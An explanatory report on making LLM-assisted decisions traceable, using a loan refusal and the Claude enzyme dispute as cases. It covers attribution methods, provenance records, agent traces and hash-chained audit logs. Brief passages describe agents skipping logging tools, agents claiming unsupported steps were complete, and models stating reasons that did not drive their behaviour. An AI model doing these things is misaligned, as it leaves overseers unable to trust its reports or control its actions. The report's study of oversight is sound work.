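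As of December 2026, no method can produce a complete, verified account of why a large language model made any decision it is given. The loan case would be hard because the applicant's papers and the lending policy run to thousands of words, and the recommendation contains many words, while an attribution graph traces the choice of only one. Barez and colleagues report that training the feature-based replacement for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and that doing so for the largest models is still not feasible. Many recent models also send each piece of text through only a few of their many internal subnetworks. Changing something early in the process may change which subnetworks are used later, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the original change.

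A deeper difficulty is that several explanations can fit the same evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which one team explained in 2023 how small neural networks had learned a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and researchers had studied them carefully for years.

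*Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, concludes that current ways of overseeing AI, including reading models' internals, are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. The report draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review.

### From an answer back to the training data

Tracing an answer to the texts a model learned from is a separate task, and the most direct way is to look for matching words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which are usually long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping passages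 and ranks the documents by how relevant they seem to the whole conversation.

The tool looks up phrases in an index, because scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

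When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data and showed the documents that contained them. A user can often follow a link to the original web page and judge whether it is trustworthy. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer. The model might have learned the fact from many other pages that worded it differently.

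Matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a matching passage into short pieces, which occur in many documents. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than another method did, although it did better on very short ones.

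Influence estimates answer a different question: how would the model's answer change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training? The standard formula is

I = −∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights and z for the training document. L is the model's error on that document, and M is the quantity to be explained, such as the model's error on a test question. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights. H, a table of second derivatives, describes how the error on all the training data curves around the current weights, and so how far a push would move them. ∇M converts this movement into a change in M. If I is −2 and the document receives an extra weight of 0.01 in training, the error on the test question falls by roughly 0.02.

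An influence estimate can identify a document that shares no phrase with the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a translation, where the method found influential training documents even though none matched exactly. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The simple formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true. Better versions avoid this assumption and are becoming practical for models with billions of weights, but errors, randomness in training and the amount of computation required still limit them at the largest scale.

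Both methods need the training data. Matching uses only the answer and the training data, while influence estimates also need the weights and include the document z in their formula. Outsiders therefore can't use either method if a developer releases the weights but keeps the training data secret. If the developer shares part of the data, outsiders can search that part, but finding nothing there proves little.

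### Are open developers more transparent?

Companies that publish weights are, on average, more open about other things as well. Stanford CRFM reports that in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the five developers with open-weights flagship models outscored the eight others in every domain.

But the five differ a great deal. Wan and colleagues give IBM and AI21 Labs an average score of 81, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average of only 30. The latter three all finished in the bottom half, and Meta's score had fallen by 29 points in a year. All three are among the most influential open developers, so someone who downloads a popular open model may well get very little information with it.

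The published scores average about 50 for the open developers and 35 for the others. Much of this gap comes from IBM's score of 95. Without IBM, the other four open developers average about 39. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, as does Writer, which scored almost as well with closed weights. Demands from business customers may explain the high scores better than open weights do, but 13 companies are too few to be sure.

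Training data is one of the topics companies disclosed least about, so the information people need to trace answers to their sources is also among the hardest to get.

### The loan case with public weights

The engineer now has the bank's model but not the expired lending policy. The bank's software included the policy in the model's input for this case, and processing that input did not change the weights. The engineer's file is identical to the one anyone could have downloaded before the applicant contacted the bank.

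The engineer could try to reconstruct the case by giving the model the applicant's details and the current policy. If the model recommends approval, the bank's system might have used the wrong policy. But the engineer doesn't know the bank's instructions, or whether the bank trained the model further on its own past cases, so the bank could fairly reply that the engineer had tested a different system.

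A search of the training data might even mislead the engineer. The phrase "unstable employment" and a debt limit of 35% surely both occur in many documents about lending. A tool that highlighted these matches would make it look as if the model had learned the limit in training, when the limit came from the bank's own files.

If the bank hands over the complete text that its system sent to the model, the engineer can read the 35% limit there and use the weights to test whether it mattered. The engineer can change the limit to 40%, run the original and edited texts many times, and compare how often the model recommends refusal. With the right model version and settings, this requires neither attribution graphs nor the developer's cooperation, but the bank must have kept the text.

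### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a repeating pattern of DNA. It resembles the CRISPR system that scientists use to edit genes, but nobody yet knows what it does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report from October, Anthropic says it asked Claude to search a database for interesting new examples of the enzyme. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20, and one agent then noticed the repeating pattern. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

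A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Irish Times, describes how the group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key unpublished findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

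NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used the unpublished work. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed credit only for recognising the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern too. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Claude is said to have found by itself. The two could therefore have reached the same result without either copying the other.

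If Anthropic released the weights of the model that did the search, Mestre could give the model the opening of a paragraph from an unpublished draft and measure the probability it assigns to each word that follows. If the model reproduced a long and unusual passage exactly, that would be strong evidence that the draft had been in its training data. If it did not, the draft might still have been in the data, since a model can learn an idea from a text without being able to recite it. A search of the complete training data would be a much better test of Anthropic's denial, if outsiders could confirm the data was complete.

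With the weights, other scientists could also repeat the search. If they succeeded, that would show that the model can find the system from a general instruction, which would support Anthropic's account of how the discovery happened. It would not show whether the model relied on Mestre's drafts, because a model trained on them would presumably succeed too. A failure would be hard to interpret, since agents may take different paths each time and the original search took as many as 19,950 agent-hours.

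Outsiders would learn even less from the weights about how much the scientists guided the agents, because the weights would be the same whether somebody had typed a general request or had told an agent exactly where to look. When the New York Times reported on the dispute, Anthropic had not published the precise prompts. To settle this question, outsiders would need those prompts, any later messages to the agents, and a record of who or what chose the 20 finalists. Anthropic could publish all of these without releasing the weights.

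## What a record of one decision must contain

An engineer with the model's weights still needs the text that the bank's system sent to the model, and anyone who wants to settle the dispute over Claude's enzymes needs the instructions that Anthropic's scientists gave their agents. Both lack a record of one specific occasion. Servers keep some records almost automatically, but few of them would help a rejected applicant.

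### Traceability and the terms people confuse it with

Under the standard in Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), an organisation must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, well enough to explain why the system behaves as it does. In the loan case, the technical explanation is that a search program retrieved a policy with a 35% limit. Kroll's standard also requires the organisation to explain who was supposed to remove old policies from the files and why nobody did.

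Engineering standards cover part of what a decision record must contain. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) collects several definitions of traceability. An international software standard defines it as how well people can establish relationships between items, such as a requirement and the test for it. A technical report defines it as how far each element of a product establishes its reason for existing. Nobody at the bank could have given such a reason for an expired policy in the search files. NIST defines it as the ability to trace a security-relevant action to whoever the system was acting for.

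Several related terms often stand in for traceability, but each can exist without it:

- Logging means writing down events as they occur. A server that notes "10:42:07, request completed" keeps a log, but nobody can tell from it which applicant the request concerned.
- Monitoring means watching a running system for trouble. A counter that shows refusals rising from 30% to 45% in a week can alert the bank without storing a single case.
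- Provenance is where a document or a piece of data came from and what people did to it. The bank's lawyers may have every signed draft of the lending policy and still have no list of the decisions that relied on it.
- An explanation gives reasons. The applicant's refusal letter gives one, "unstable employment", and the bank could have sent it after deleting everything else.

Traceability requires some provenance, but it doesn't require computer logs, monitoring or an explanation. For example, a paper file from 1985 could make a loan refusal traceable if it kept the application, the relevant page of the rule book, the clerk's calculations and the manager's signature under one file number. An investigator could work back from the refusal to the rule and the manager, even if no computer logged the decision, nobody monitored refusal rates and the file gave no reason.

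### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the excuse that modern AI is too complex to keep such a record. People build a system for a purpose, and at some point they decide that it is good enough to use. They must have had reasons, and they can give them even if nobody can follow the system's inner workings. If they can't, they chose to use something they had not examined, which Kroll calls malpractice.

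According to Kroll, a design record should explain who set the requirements and how, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the system meets its requirements in practice. These answers can matter more than seeing how the system works internally. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. A reviewer can reject that model without following its calculations, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy.

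The argument was made before banks could build loan systems around large language models, and nobody can yet fully explain why such a model produced a particular answer. Most of the argument still holds, because a bank can record which policy file its search program retrieved even though the model's weights are hard to interpret. A bank that cannot say which version of the file it used therefore has no technical excuse. The argument is weaker where a company has bought a general-purpose model because its competitors did, since calling that malpractice assigns blame without supplying the missing reasons for a decision.

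Kroll is also sceptical about explaining decisions one at a time, and would rather have designers publish their assumptions and test the results across groups. One of Kroll's examples is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether people will be re-arrested. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. The bank needs both case files and a design record, because no single case file would have revealed that disparity and a design record would not have revealed the expired lending policy.

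### What the outcome depends on

A simple formula shows what a record of one decision has to cover. The model's recommendation y is

y = f(W, P, x, R, T, s, ε)

W stands for the weights, P for the standing instructions, x for the applicant's information, R for the retrieved material and T for the results of tools, such as a calculator or a credit check. The settings s include the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. ε stands for chance, which comes from the random numbers the software uses to pick words and from tiny differences in how computers round numbers.

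The bank's decision d then depends on the recommendation, on any fixed rules B in the surrounding software and on what the loan officer does, h:

d = g(y, B, h)

Each term the bank fails to record leaves a question it may never be able to answer. If it records everything except R, nobody can tell whether the model received a retrieved limit of 35% or 40%, because the recommendation "refuse, unstable employment" is compatible with both. Without h, nobody knows whether the officer considered the case or just clicked. Without the exact version of W, a later test could examine the wrong model, because the developer may have replaced the original in the meantime.

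Sometimes people can work out a missing term from the others. If the recommendation had mentioned "the 35% limit", the applicant would have had a strong clue to the missing term. The bank also doesn't need to store a copy of every term for every case. For the weights, an identifying number is enough, as long as somebody keeps the weights themselves.

Scientists who let models steer their computations face the same problem. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, notes that a record showing that task B followed task A does not explain why the system chose B over C. At a minimum, the record must identify the model version, the input, the rule or threshold that turned the model's output into a choice, and the choice itself. Alnasir also lists easily forgotten items, such as the software that prepares the data, which in the loan case is the program that reads the applicant's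 documents. If it had misread monthly debts of 1,520 as 1,250, the ratio would have been about 31% instead of 38%. The bank would need both the original document and the extracted figure to notice the error.

### Linking the fields into a chain

A record of a decision is hard to use if it doesn't show how its fields connect. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2019) proposes recording the whole chain of data leading up to a decision, the effects that follow from it, and the organisations involved. The paper focuses on systems made of other systems, which may belong to different companies. A faulty sensor in one of them can cause bad decisions several steps away, where nobody knows the sensor exists.

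Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture the data. With "disclosed" provenance, programmers decide in advance what an application should record. The records are tidy but miss whatever the programmers did not think of. With "observed" provenance, the underlying platform records every flow of data between programs. In the loan case, it would show that the search program opened a certain file and when, even if nobody had thought to record policy versions. But the resulting records are enormous and confusing. Singh and colleagues expect that most organisations will need a combination, with people adding by hand what no software can observe, such as an employee's intentions.

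Such records can also prevent mistakes. Singh and colleagues suggest, for example, using them to filter out expired data automatically. If each policy file had carried an end date, a simple check could have removed the old version before the model received it.

The most widely used format for such chains is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Entities are things, such as documents and data. Activities use entities and generate new ones. Agents are the people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility for an activity, so the term covers much more than AI agents.

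W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) explains the format with the example of a blogger, Betty, who spots what looks like an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She can use the chart's record to find out which steps to check and whom to ask. It shows that a man named Derek, acting on behalf of a company called Chart Generators Inc., combined a government dataset with a list of regions and then drew the chart from the result.

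In the loan case, the refusal letter, the recommendation and the lending policy are entities. Recommending and confirming are activities, and the loan officer is an agent acting on behalf of the bank. Each link points back in time. The letter links to the confirming activity that generated it, which links to the recommendation it used. The recommendation links to the recommending activity that generated it, which links to the policy it used. Anyone who starts from the letter can therefore reach the policy's 35% limit in four steps.

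PROV treats a document that people revise over time and each of its versions as separate entities. If the bank links each refusal to "the lending policy" instead of to version 6, its record will be valid PROV but will not show the mistake. PROV can express the distinction but does not require it, because the format leaves open what a bank or a newspaper should record.

### Schemas for decision events

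A schema, a fixed list of fields that every record must follow, can close this gap. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes one for systems such as fraud detectors. Its fields fall into six groups: the context of the decision, the logic that produced it, its connections to other systems, indicators of its quality, any human override, and timing.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), a later paper by the same author, explains the purpose with an example. A model gives a payment a fraud score of 0.72. The bank reviews payments that score 0.75 or more, so this one goes through, and it later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator who has the model and the inputs can reproduce the score. But judging whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that type of payment also requires the threshold, the rule that applied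 it and the facts that informed it. Many existing logs contain enough to reproduce the score but not to judge the threshold. Similarly, in the loan case, running the same model on the same text might reproduce the refusal without anyone noticing that the policy had expired.

The schema has three levels of detail. A lightweight record has only the required fields, a sampled one adds abbreviated logic and context, and a full one fills in every group. The lighter records keep costs down for a system that checks thousands of payments a second. They suit loans less well, because nobody knows in advance which refusal an applicant will dispute. Cost is also a weak reason to use them for loans. If the text of a full record takes up 100 kilobytes, a million applications a year need about 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

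Human involvement is the hardest part to record. The override fields cover who stepped in, with what authority, what they decided instead and how long after the system's output they acted. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes similar rules for AI-written descriptions of data, requiring a named reviewer and a rationale for every intervention, along with the versions of the model and its instructions. The override fields are most informative when somebody disagrees with the system, but the loan officer agreed, which probably happens far more often. Solozobov concedes that the record alone cannot show whether a person's review was substantive or a formality. The bank could at least record what the officer opened and how long the case was on the screen.

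### Material that was retrieved and rules that governed

Even when the bank knows which retrieved document influenced a decision, that document may not justify it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an outcome from the evidence that supports it. For example, a false note in a system's memory can cause an action without being evidence for it.

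Organisations also have to ask which document had authority. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) defines G as the set of records that are in force, authoritative and applicable to the case, and C as the set of records that the system cites as governing its action. The citations are sound if every cited record is in G (C ⊆ G). Where every record in G is needed to justify the action, the citations are complete only if they also include all of G (G ⊆ C). If the bank's system cites version 6 of the lending policy when version 7 is in force, its citations are neither sound nor complete.

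A system can choose the right action and still cite the wrong records for it. Salas tested Phi-4, a small language model, on five invented office scenarios with 13 records, including drafts, expired waivers and policies from other departments. Each scenario ran three times. In the simplest setup that retrieved records, the model received the four most relevant ones, chose an action and cited the records that governed it. It was instructed to reject drafts, expired waivers and similar records. The model chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in 6 of them it cited records that did not govern the action.

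All six errors came from two scenarios, neither of which had a governing record. For a harmless change to a website's colours, the model cited an exception meant for internal tools and a standard for public branding. For an unresolved proposal to use biometric data, it cited a research note. The model seems to have been predisposed to cite a record even when none applied.

Salas also added a separate step in which the model first judged which records applied. When this step ran only for cases the system had flagged as consequential, the errors disappeared. When it ran for every case, the model accepted an irrelevant exception in 2 of 15 runs. Part of the better result came from not searching at all in the harmless scenario, so the model had no irrelevant records to cite.

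Recording links between rules and work also helps when a rule changes. In another test, a privacy rule changed after a system had completed six tasks, only one of which depended on it. Over three runs, a workflow without recorded links repeated all six tasks each time, for a total of 18, while a workflow with links repeated only 3. Both ended up to date. A bank with such links could find every applicant whose case involved version 6 and leave the others alone.

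The scenarios are few and Salas wrote them all, so the results are weak evidence about real offices. The paper also reports that a rule for detecting incomplete case files worked on Salas's own examples but failed on 30 new files, which separate AI agents prepared and reviewed. The rule caught all 23 files that the reviewers considered incomplete, but it also blocked all 7 that they considered complete. Software can reliably check whether a policy's end date has passed, but deciding whether a policy on "stable employment" covers a seasonal worker with ten years at the same hotel takes judgment. A record can only show who made that judgment.

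### The loan case, field by field

Suppose that the bank built its loan system with document and search software from a vendor, and that a cloud company runs the model. A full trace of the refusal might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 20417, 9 June 2026, 10:42 | Bank |
| Model | Exact version, with a number that identifies the weights | Developer keeps the weights; cloud host knows which version ran |
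| Instructions | Loan assessment text, version 12 | Bank |
| Applicant's papers | Originals of all papers | Bank |
| Extracted figures | Income 4,000 a month; debts 1,520 a month; version of the reading program | Bank has the figures; vendor keeps the program |
| Search | Search terms, files searched, four passages found | Bank has the results; vendor knows how the ranking works |
| Retrieved policy | Lending policy, version 6; limit 35%; in force until 31 March 2026 | Bank |
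| Tool result | 1,520 ÷ 4,000 = 38% | Bank |
| Settings and chance | Temperature 0.2; starting number for the random choices | Cloud host |
| Recommendation | "Refuse: unstable employment" | Bank |
| Fixed rules | All papers present: passed | Bank |
| Human action | Officer 114 confirmed after 40 seconds without opening the policy | Bank |
| Outcome | Refusal letter sent | Bank |

The row for the retrieved policy shows the mistake. The system used version 6 on 9 June, after it had expired on 31 March. An entry with only the file name "lending_policy.pdf" would not have shown this, since the old and new versions could easily have the same name.

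The table doesn't show that the old limit caused the refusal, but it records the inputs needed to rerun the case with the current limit. It also doesn't show why version 6 was still among the files. Explaining that would require a separate history of the policy, including who approved version 7 and who was supposed to withdraw version 6.

No single company holds all the records needed to trace a decision. The developer has the weights but no record of application 20417. The cloud host knows which version of the model ran, but may delete its request records long before the applicant complains. Singh and colleagues observe that people usually lose sight of data once it moves from one organisation to another. Only the bank deals with the applicant, so it should collect the other companies' version numbers at the time of the decision and write into its contracts how long they must keep their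 other records. If all the companies use the same case number, their records can be matched without the bank copying everything, which also limits how many places store the applicant's financial details.

Each company has mixed motives for keeping good records, because a trace may either prove it was at fault or clear it of blame. In this case, a trace would largely clear the model's developer, and perhaps also the vendor, whose program searched the files that the bank gave it.

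### When the system takes many steps

The loan system described so far follows a fixed sequence of steps. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the next steps, calls tools and may hand tasks to other agents. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) mentions a coding agent that worked for 25 hours on one job. The paper argues that people need to oversee such a system's tool calls, access to data, delegation to other agents and requests for human approval, as well as its final output.

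Here is how an agent might have handled the same application:

| Step | Parent | What happened | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Officer asks the agent to assess the application | Bank |
| 2 | 1 | Agent drafts a plan to recommend approval | Officer's request |
| 3 | 1 | Agent searches the files and receives policy version 6 | Officer's request |
| 4 | 1 | Agent drops the plan because 38% exceeds 35% | Officer's request |
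| 5 | 1 | Agent asks to see the credit file; officer approves | Officer's approval, for this file only |
| 6 | 1 | Agent gives the employment check to a second agent | Officer's request |
| 7 | 6 | Second agent reads the contracts and reports "unstable employment" | First agent's request |
| 8 | 1 | Agent recommends refusal for unstable employment | Officer's request |

Each step has a parent, the step that started it. An investigator who doubts the employment check can trace it from step 7 back to step 6 and then to the officer's request. PROV can also represent this, using links that show who acted on behalf of whom. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to AI agents because earlier extensions lacked concepts for them.

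The abandoned plan in steps 2 and 4 is the most revealing part of the record. The agent planned to recommend approval until it found the expired limit, yet its final recommendation mentions only employment. A bank that kept only the steps leading to the final recommendation would lose this evidence. An investigator can see from the note in step 4 which change to test, but the note doesn't prove that the expired limit changed the recommendation, since models can write down reasons that did not drive their behaviour.

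Parent links don't show which earlier results a step used. Steps 3 and 8 share a parent, but a separate link has to record that the recommendation in step 8 used the policy from step 3. Without such links, an investigator knows the order of events but must guess how information moved between them.

Engineers already have tools for recording steps and their parents. The best known is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. Wang and colleagues name it among the foundations of their framework. It records an identifier for each step, its start and end times, and the identifier of its parent. Its conventions for generative AI add fields such as the model the software requested and the model that answered. These can differ, as when Anthropic serves an answer from another model after blocking a request. In the 2025 versions of the conventions, recording the full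 text of instructions and messages was optional and off by default. A bank that kept the default settings could therefore have a list of steps that looked complete but omitted the 35% limit.

An agent may also say that a step is complete without the required evidence. Salas had a model carry out the steps for approving a supplier, one of which lacked that evidence. The model had reviewed its plan beforehand and the plan was correct, but in all three runs the ordinary workflow accepted the claim that the unsupported step was complete. A trace should therefore record "Checked the current policy" as a claim and link to the file that the agent opened.

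It makes sense to divide the work according to who can see what:

- The model's developer identifies each version and announces changes that could affect behaviour.
- The company that builds the agent writes the software that records tool calls, their inputs and results, and rejected plans.
- The cloud host ties each agent's credentials to the environment where it is supposed to run, so that another program can't act under its name.
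- The deployer, here the bank, decides which details its cases require, protects the records and makes sure that somebody looks at them.
- Where agents from several companies work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them keeps the records consistent.

The last of these duties is the most likely to go unmet. Solozobov compared four types of system on paper to see how many of the schema's six groups each could fill. Programs with fixed rules could fill five, while agents could fill none because they spread a decision over many steps, leave the evidence with different companies and make it unclear who is responsible.

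That result depends partly on the schema, which assumes an identifiable decision at an identifiable point. The table of eight steps shows that a chain can record a decision without such a point. As a remedy, Luo and Leon-Garcia also propose placing software between the agents and everything they use to record each interaction, so that the record doesn't depend on what agents report about themselves. Their prototype demonstrates only selected parts of this design, and the software could not record what happens inside another company's agent. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on the subject and found no benchmark that tests a complete chain, so it is hard to say how well any of these proposals would work in a large bank.

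### A precedent from financial trading

Stock markets have dealt with fast automated decisions for years. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, which took effect in 2018, venues must be able to tell which orders algorithms generated, which algorithm created each one and who initiated it. When a firm reports a transaction to its regulator, it gives one identifier for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that carried it out. An algorithm's identifier must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, and the firm cannot later reuse it for another. High-frequency traders must also keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancelled ones.

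Several of these ideas would work for loans. A permanent code for each version of a loan system would let an investigator find every case that version handled. Cancelled orders, like an agent's abandoned plans, show what the system nearly did. Trading firms can identify the algorithm and the person responsible millions of times a day, so a bank could probably do the same for a few thousand loan applications.

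Under the trading rules, both the firm that sends an order and the trading venue that receives it keep records, so a regulator can compare them. Lending has no such check, because the only record of a loan decision that anyone outside the bank receives is the letter to the applicant.

The records also differ in content. An order consists of a few standard facts, such as what to buy, how many and at what price, while a loan decision can depend on a paragraph in a forty-page policy. A new version of a trading program normally gets a new code, but the loan system's behaviour changed when somebody replaced or failed to replace a document, while its program and model stayed the same. When a person and an algorithm both take part in carrying out a trade, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible, but a loan applicant needs to know what the model recommended and what the officer did with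 that recommendation.

A loan record with only the trading fields would identify the system, officer 114, the time and the refusal, but would omit the expired policy.

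## Whether the record can be trusted

The trace of application 20417 shows that the bank's system used version 6 of the lending policy on 9 June 2026. But the bank wrote and stores that trace, and will present it as evidence if the applicant sues. Before relying on the trace, an outsider needs to know that it is complete and unaltered, and that it names the model that actually ran. It also helps if somebody can replay the decision by running the recorded inputs again with the same model and settings and getting a matching result.

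None of these properties guarantees another. Each can fail while the other three hold:

| Property | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | After the complaint, an employee changes the officer's 40 seconds of review to four minutes. The model's inputs and output stay as they were. |
| Complete | The officer ran the case twice, and the software saved only the second run. |
| Right model | The cloud host used a cheaper model but reported the usual name. Given the same text, the named model also recommends refusal. |
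| Replayable | The developer has deleted the old model, so nobody can run it again. |

### How a hash chain exposes a change

Altered records are a practical problem, and some turned up in the records of a 2026 incident at Hugging Face. The usual protection is a hash chain, which relies on a hash function to turn a text or file of any length into a short value. The same text always gives the same value, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a value of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

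In a hash chain, software computes each entry's hash from its content together with the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the loan case, with invented four-character hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieved lending policy, version 6, limit 35% | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | Recommendation: refuse, unstable employment | a41c | 7e09 |
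| 3 | Officer 114 confirmed | 7e09 | c3d2 |

"GENESIS" is a fixed starting word, since nothing comes before entry 1. Suppose somebody at the bank later wants to hide the mistake and changes entry 1 to "version 7, limit 40%":

1. Anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 1 now gets 58fb, which doesn't match the stored a41c.
2. The forger replaces a41c with 58fb. Entry 1 passes the check, but entry 2 still gives a41c as the previous hash.
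3. The forger corrects that too. This changes the hash of entry 2 from 7e09 to b6d0, so entry 3 no longer fits.
4. The forger updates entry 3, whose hash becomes 19ea. Every entry fits again.

A hash chain therefore exposes edits by someone who can't also rewrite every later entry, but not edits by the bank, whose computers could rebuild a chain of millions of entries in minutes.

The bank can close this gap by giving the latest hash, c3d2, to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. It could also print the hash on the refusal letter. A rebuilt chain ends in 19ea instead, so anyone who has the original hash can tell that the record has changed without seeing the applicant's finances.

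A lodged hash also reveals whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the chain. If somebody deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, so only a person who knows the chain once ended in c3d2 will notice.

The protection starts when the hash leaves the bank. According to the documentation for an open-source logging tool from Arcaeon, security depends on the longest gap between lodged hashes, not the average. A bank that lodges a hash every midnight can still rewrite an entry from 10:42 a.m. for 13 hours and 18 minutes. That is usually good enough for loans, because an applicant is unlikely to complain before midnight. But if the lodging program fails over a long weekend, the bank can rewrite three days of decisions.

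### Two designs for audit trails

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an architecture with three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the training, deployment and serving software record events in a common format. People add approvals, exceptions to the normal controls and formal statements, each with a name and a reason. The storage layer keeps these records in a hash chain, which the bank can anchor with an outside service. In the top layer, auditors verify the chain, filter it by model or deployment, and export the part they need.

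The design also suits companies that don't want to show each other their logs. A developer can give the bank a signed pointer, which contains a reference to one entry in its log and a few facts that aren't sensitive, such as the model version. An auditor can later check that the two logs are consistent.

In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the loan case, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later consider unsuitable for the customer. With an audit trail, investigators can find out which model version and instructions were in use that day and who approved them. They would still have to study other logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice.

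When the prototype logs a request to a model, it stores hashes of the request and the response, with an optional short preview, instead of the full texts. This keeps private details out of the log, but nobody can recover the 35% limit from a hash. If the bank loses the original text, it can only use the log to check whether somebody else's copy matches, so it has to store the text somewhere for as long as it might need it.

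*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a smaller tool for reviewers who start from one conclusion and work backwards. The tool records six types of event: sources, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs. The events link backwards, as in PROV, so a reviewer who selects the refusal sees all the recorded events that led to it, along with the result of the integrity check.

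In Nakrani's test of 10,000 events, recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding the same events to an unprotected list. That is 93 times as long, but the delay is hardly noticeable because a language model takes thousands of times longer to answer. Verifying a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

Nakrani also tampered with fresh chains in 2,000 trials, 500 each for editing a field, swapping two events, deleting an event and inserting a forged one. Verification caught every change. The mathematics of hash chains predicts this result, so the test mainly shows that the program works as designed. The trials didn't include an attacker who rebuilds the rest of the chain. Nakrani acknowledges that AuditWeave can't detect such an attack by itself and leaves outside anchoring for future work.

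### Events that nobody recorded

If the loan officer ran the case twice and the software saved only the second run, the chain would still be valid and match the lodged hash, with no trace of the first run. Nakrani's guarantee covers changes to recorded events, but it depends on honest recording.

This is a bigger problem with AI agents, which may decide when to use a logging tool. Arcaeon calls the result self-report, since "anything the agent invokes, the agent can decline to invoke". Its remedy, similar to Luo and Leon-Garcia's, is to have separate software record the agent's calls. Calls that bypass that software still go unrecorded.

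Nobody can prove from a log alone that it is complete, but an auditor can compare it with figures that other people hold. Suppose the bank's log for 9 June contains 4,000 recommendations and the cloud host billed the bank for 4,130 requests. The bank has to account for the other 130, which may be harmless, such as technical tests. Numbering applications on arrival, before they reach the model, also helps because a missing case leaves a gap in the numbers. Neither method would reveal that an officer had looked at a paper file or asked a colleague.

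### Which model answered

The simplest way to identify a model is to hash its weights. Changing a single weight changes the hash. *AuditableLLM* (2025) extends this to models that a company keeps training. It adds an entry to a hash chain for each update, so an auditor can trace the updates that led to the current version. In a test, this added 3.4 milliseconds to each training step, a slowdown of 5.7%.

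These hashes show which versions existed, but not which one the cloud host ran at 10:42. The bank normally just copies the model name the host reports. A host can save money by running a smaller model or a quantized copy, in which each weight is rounded to fewer digits.

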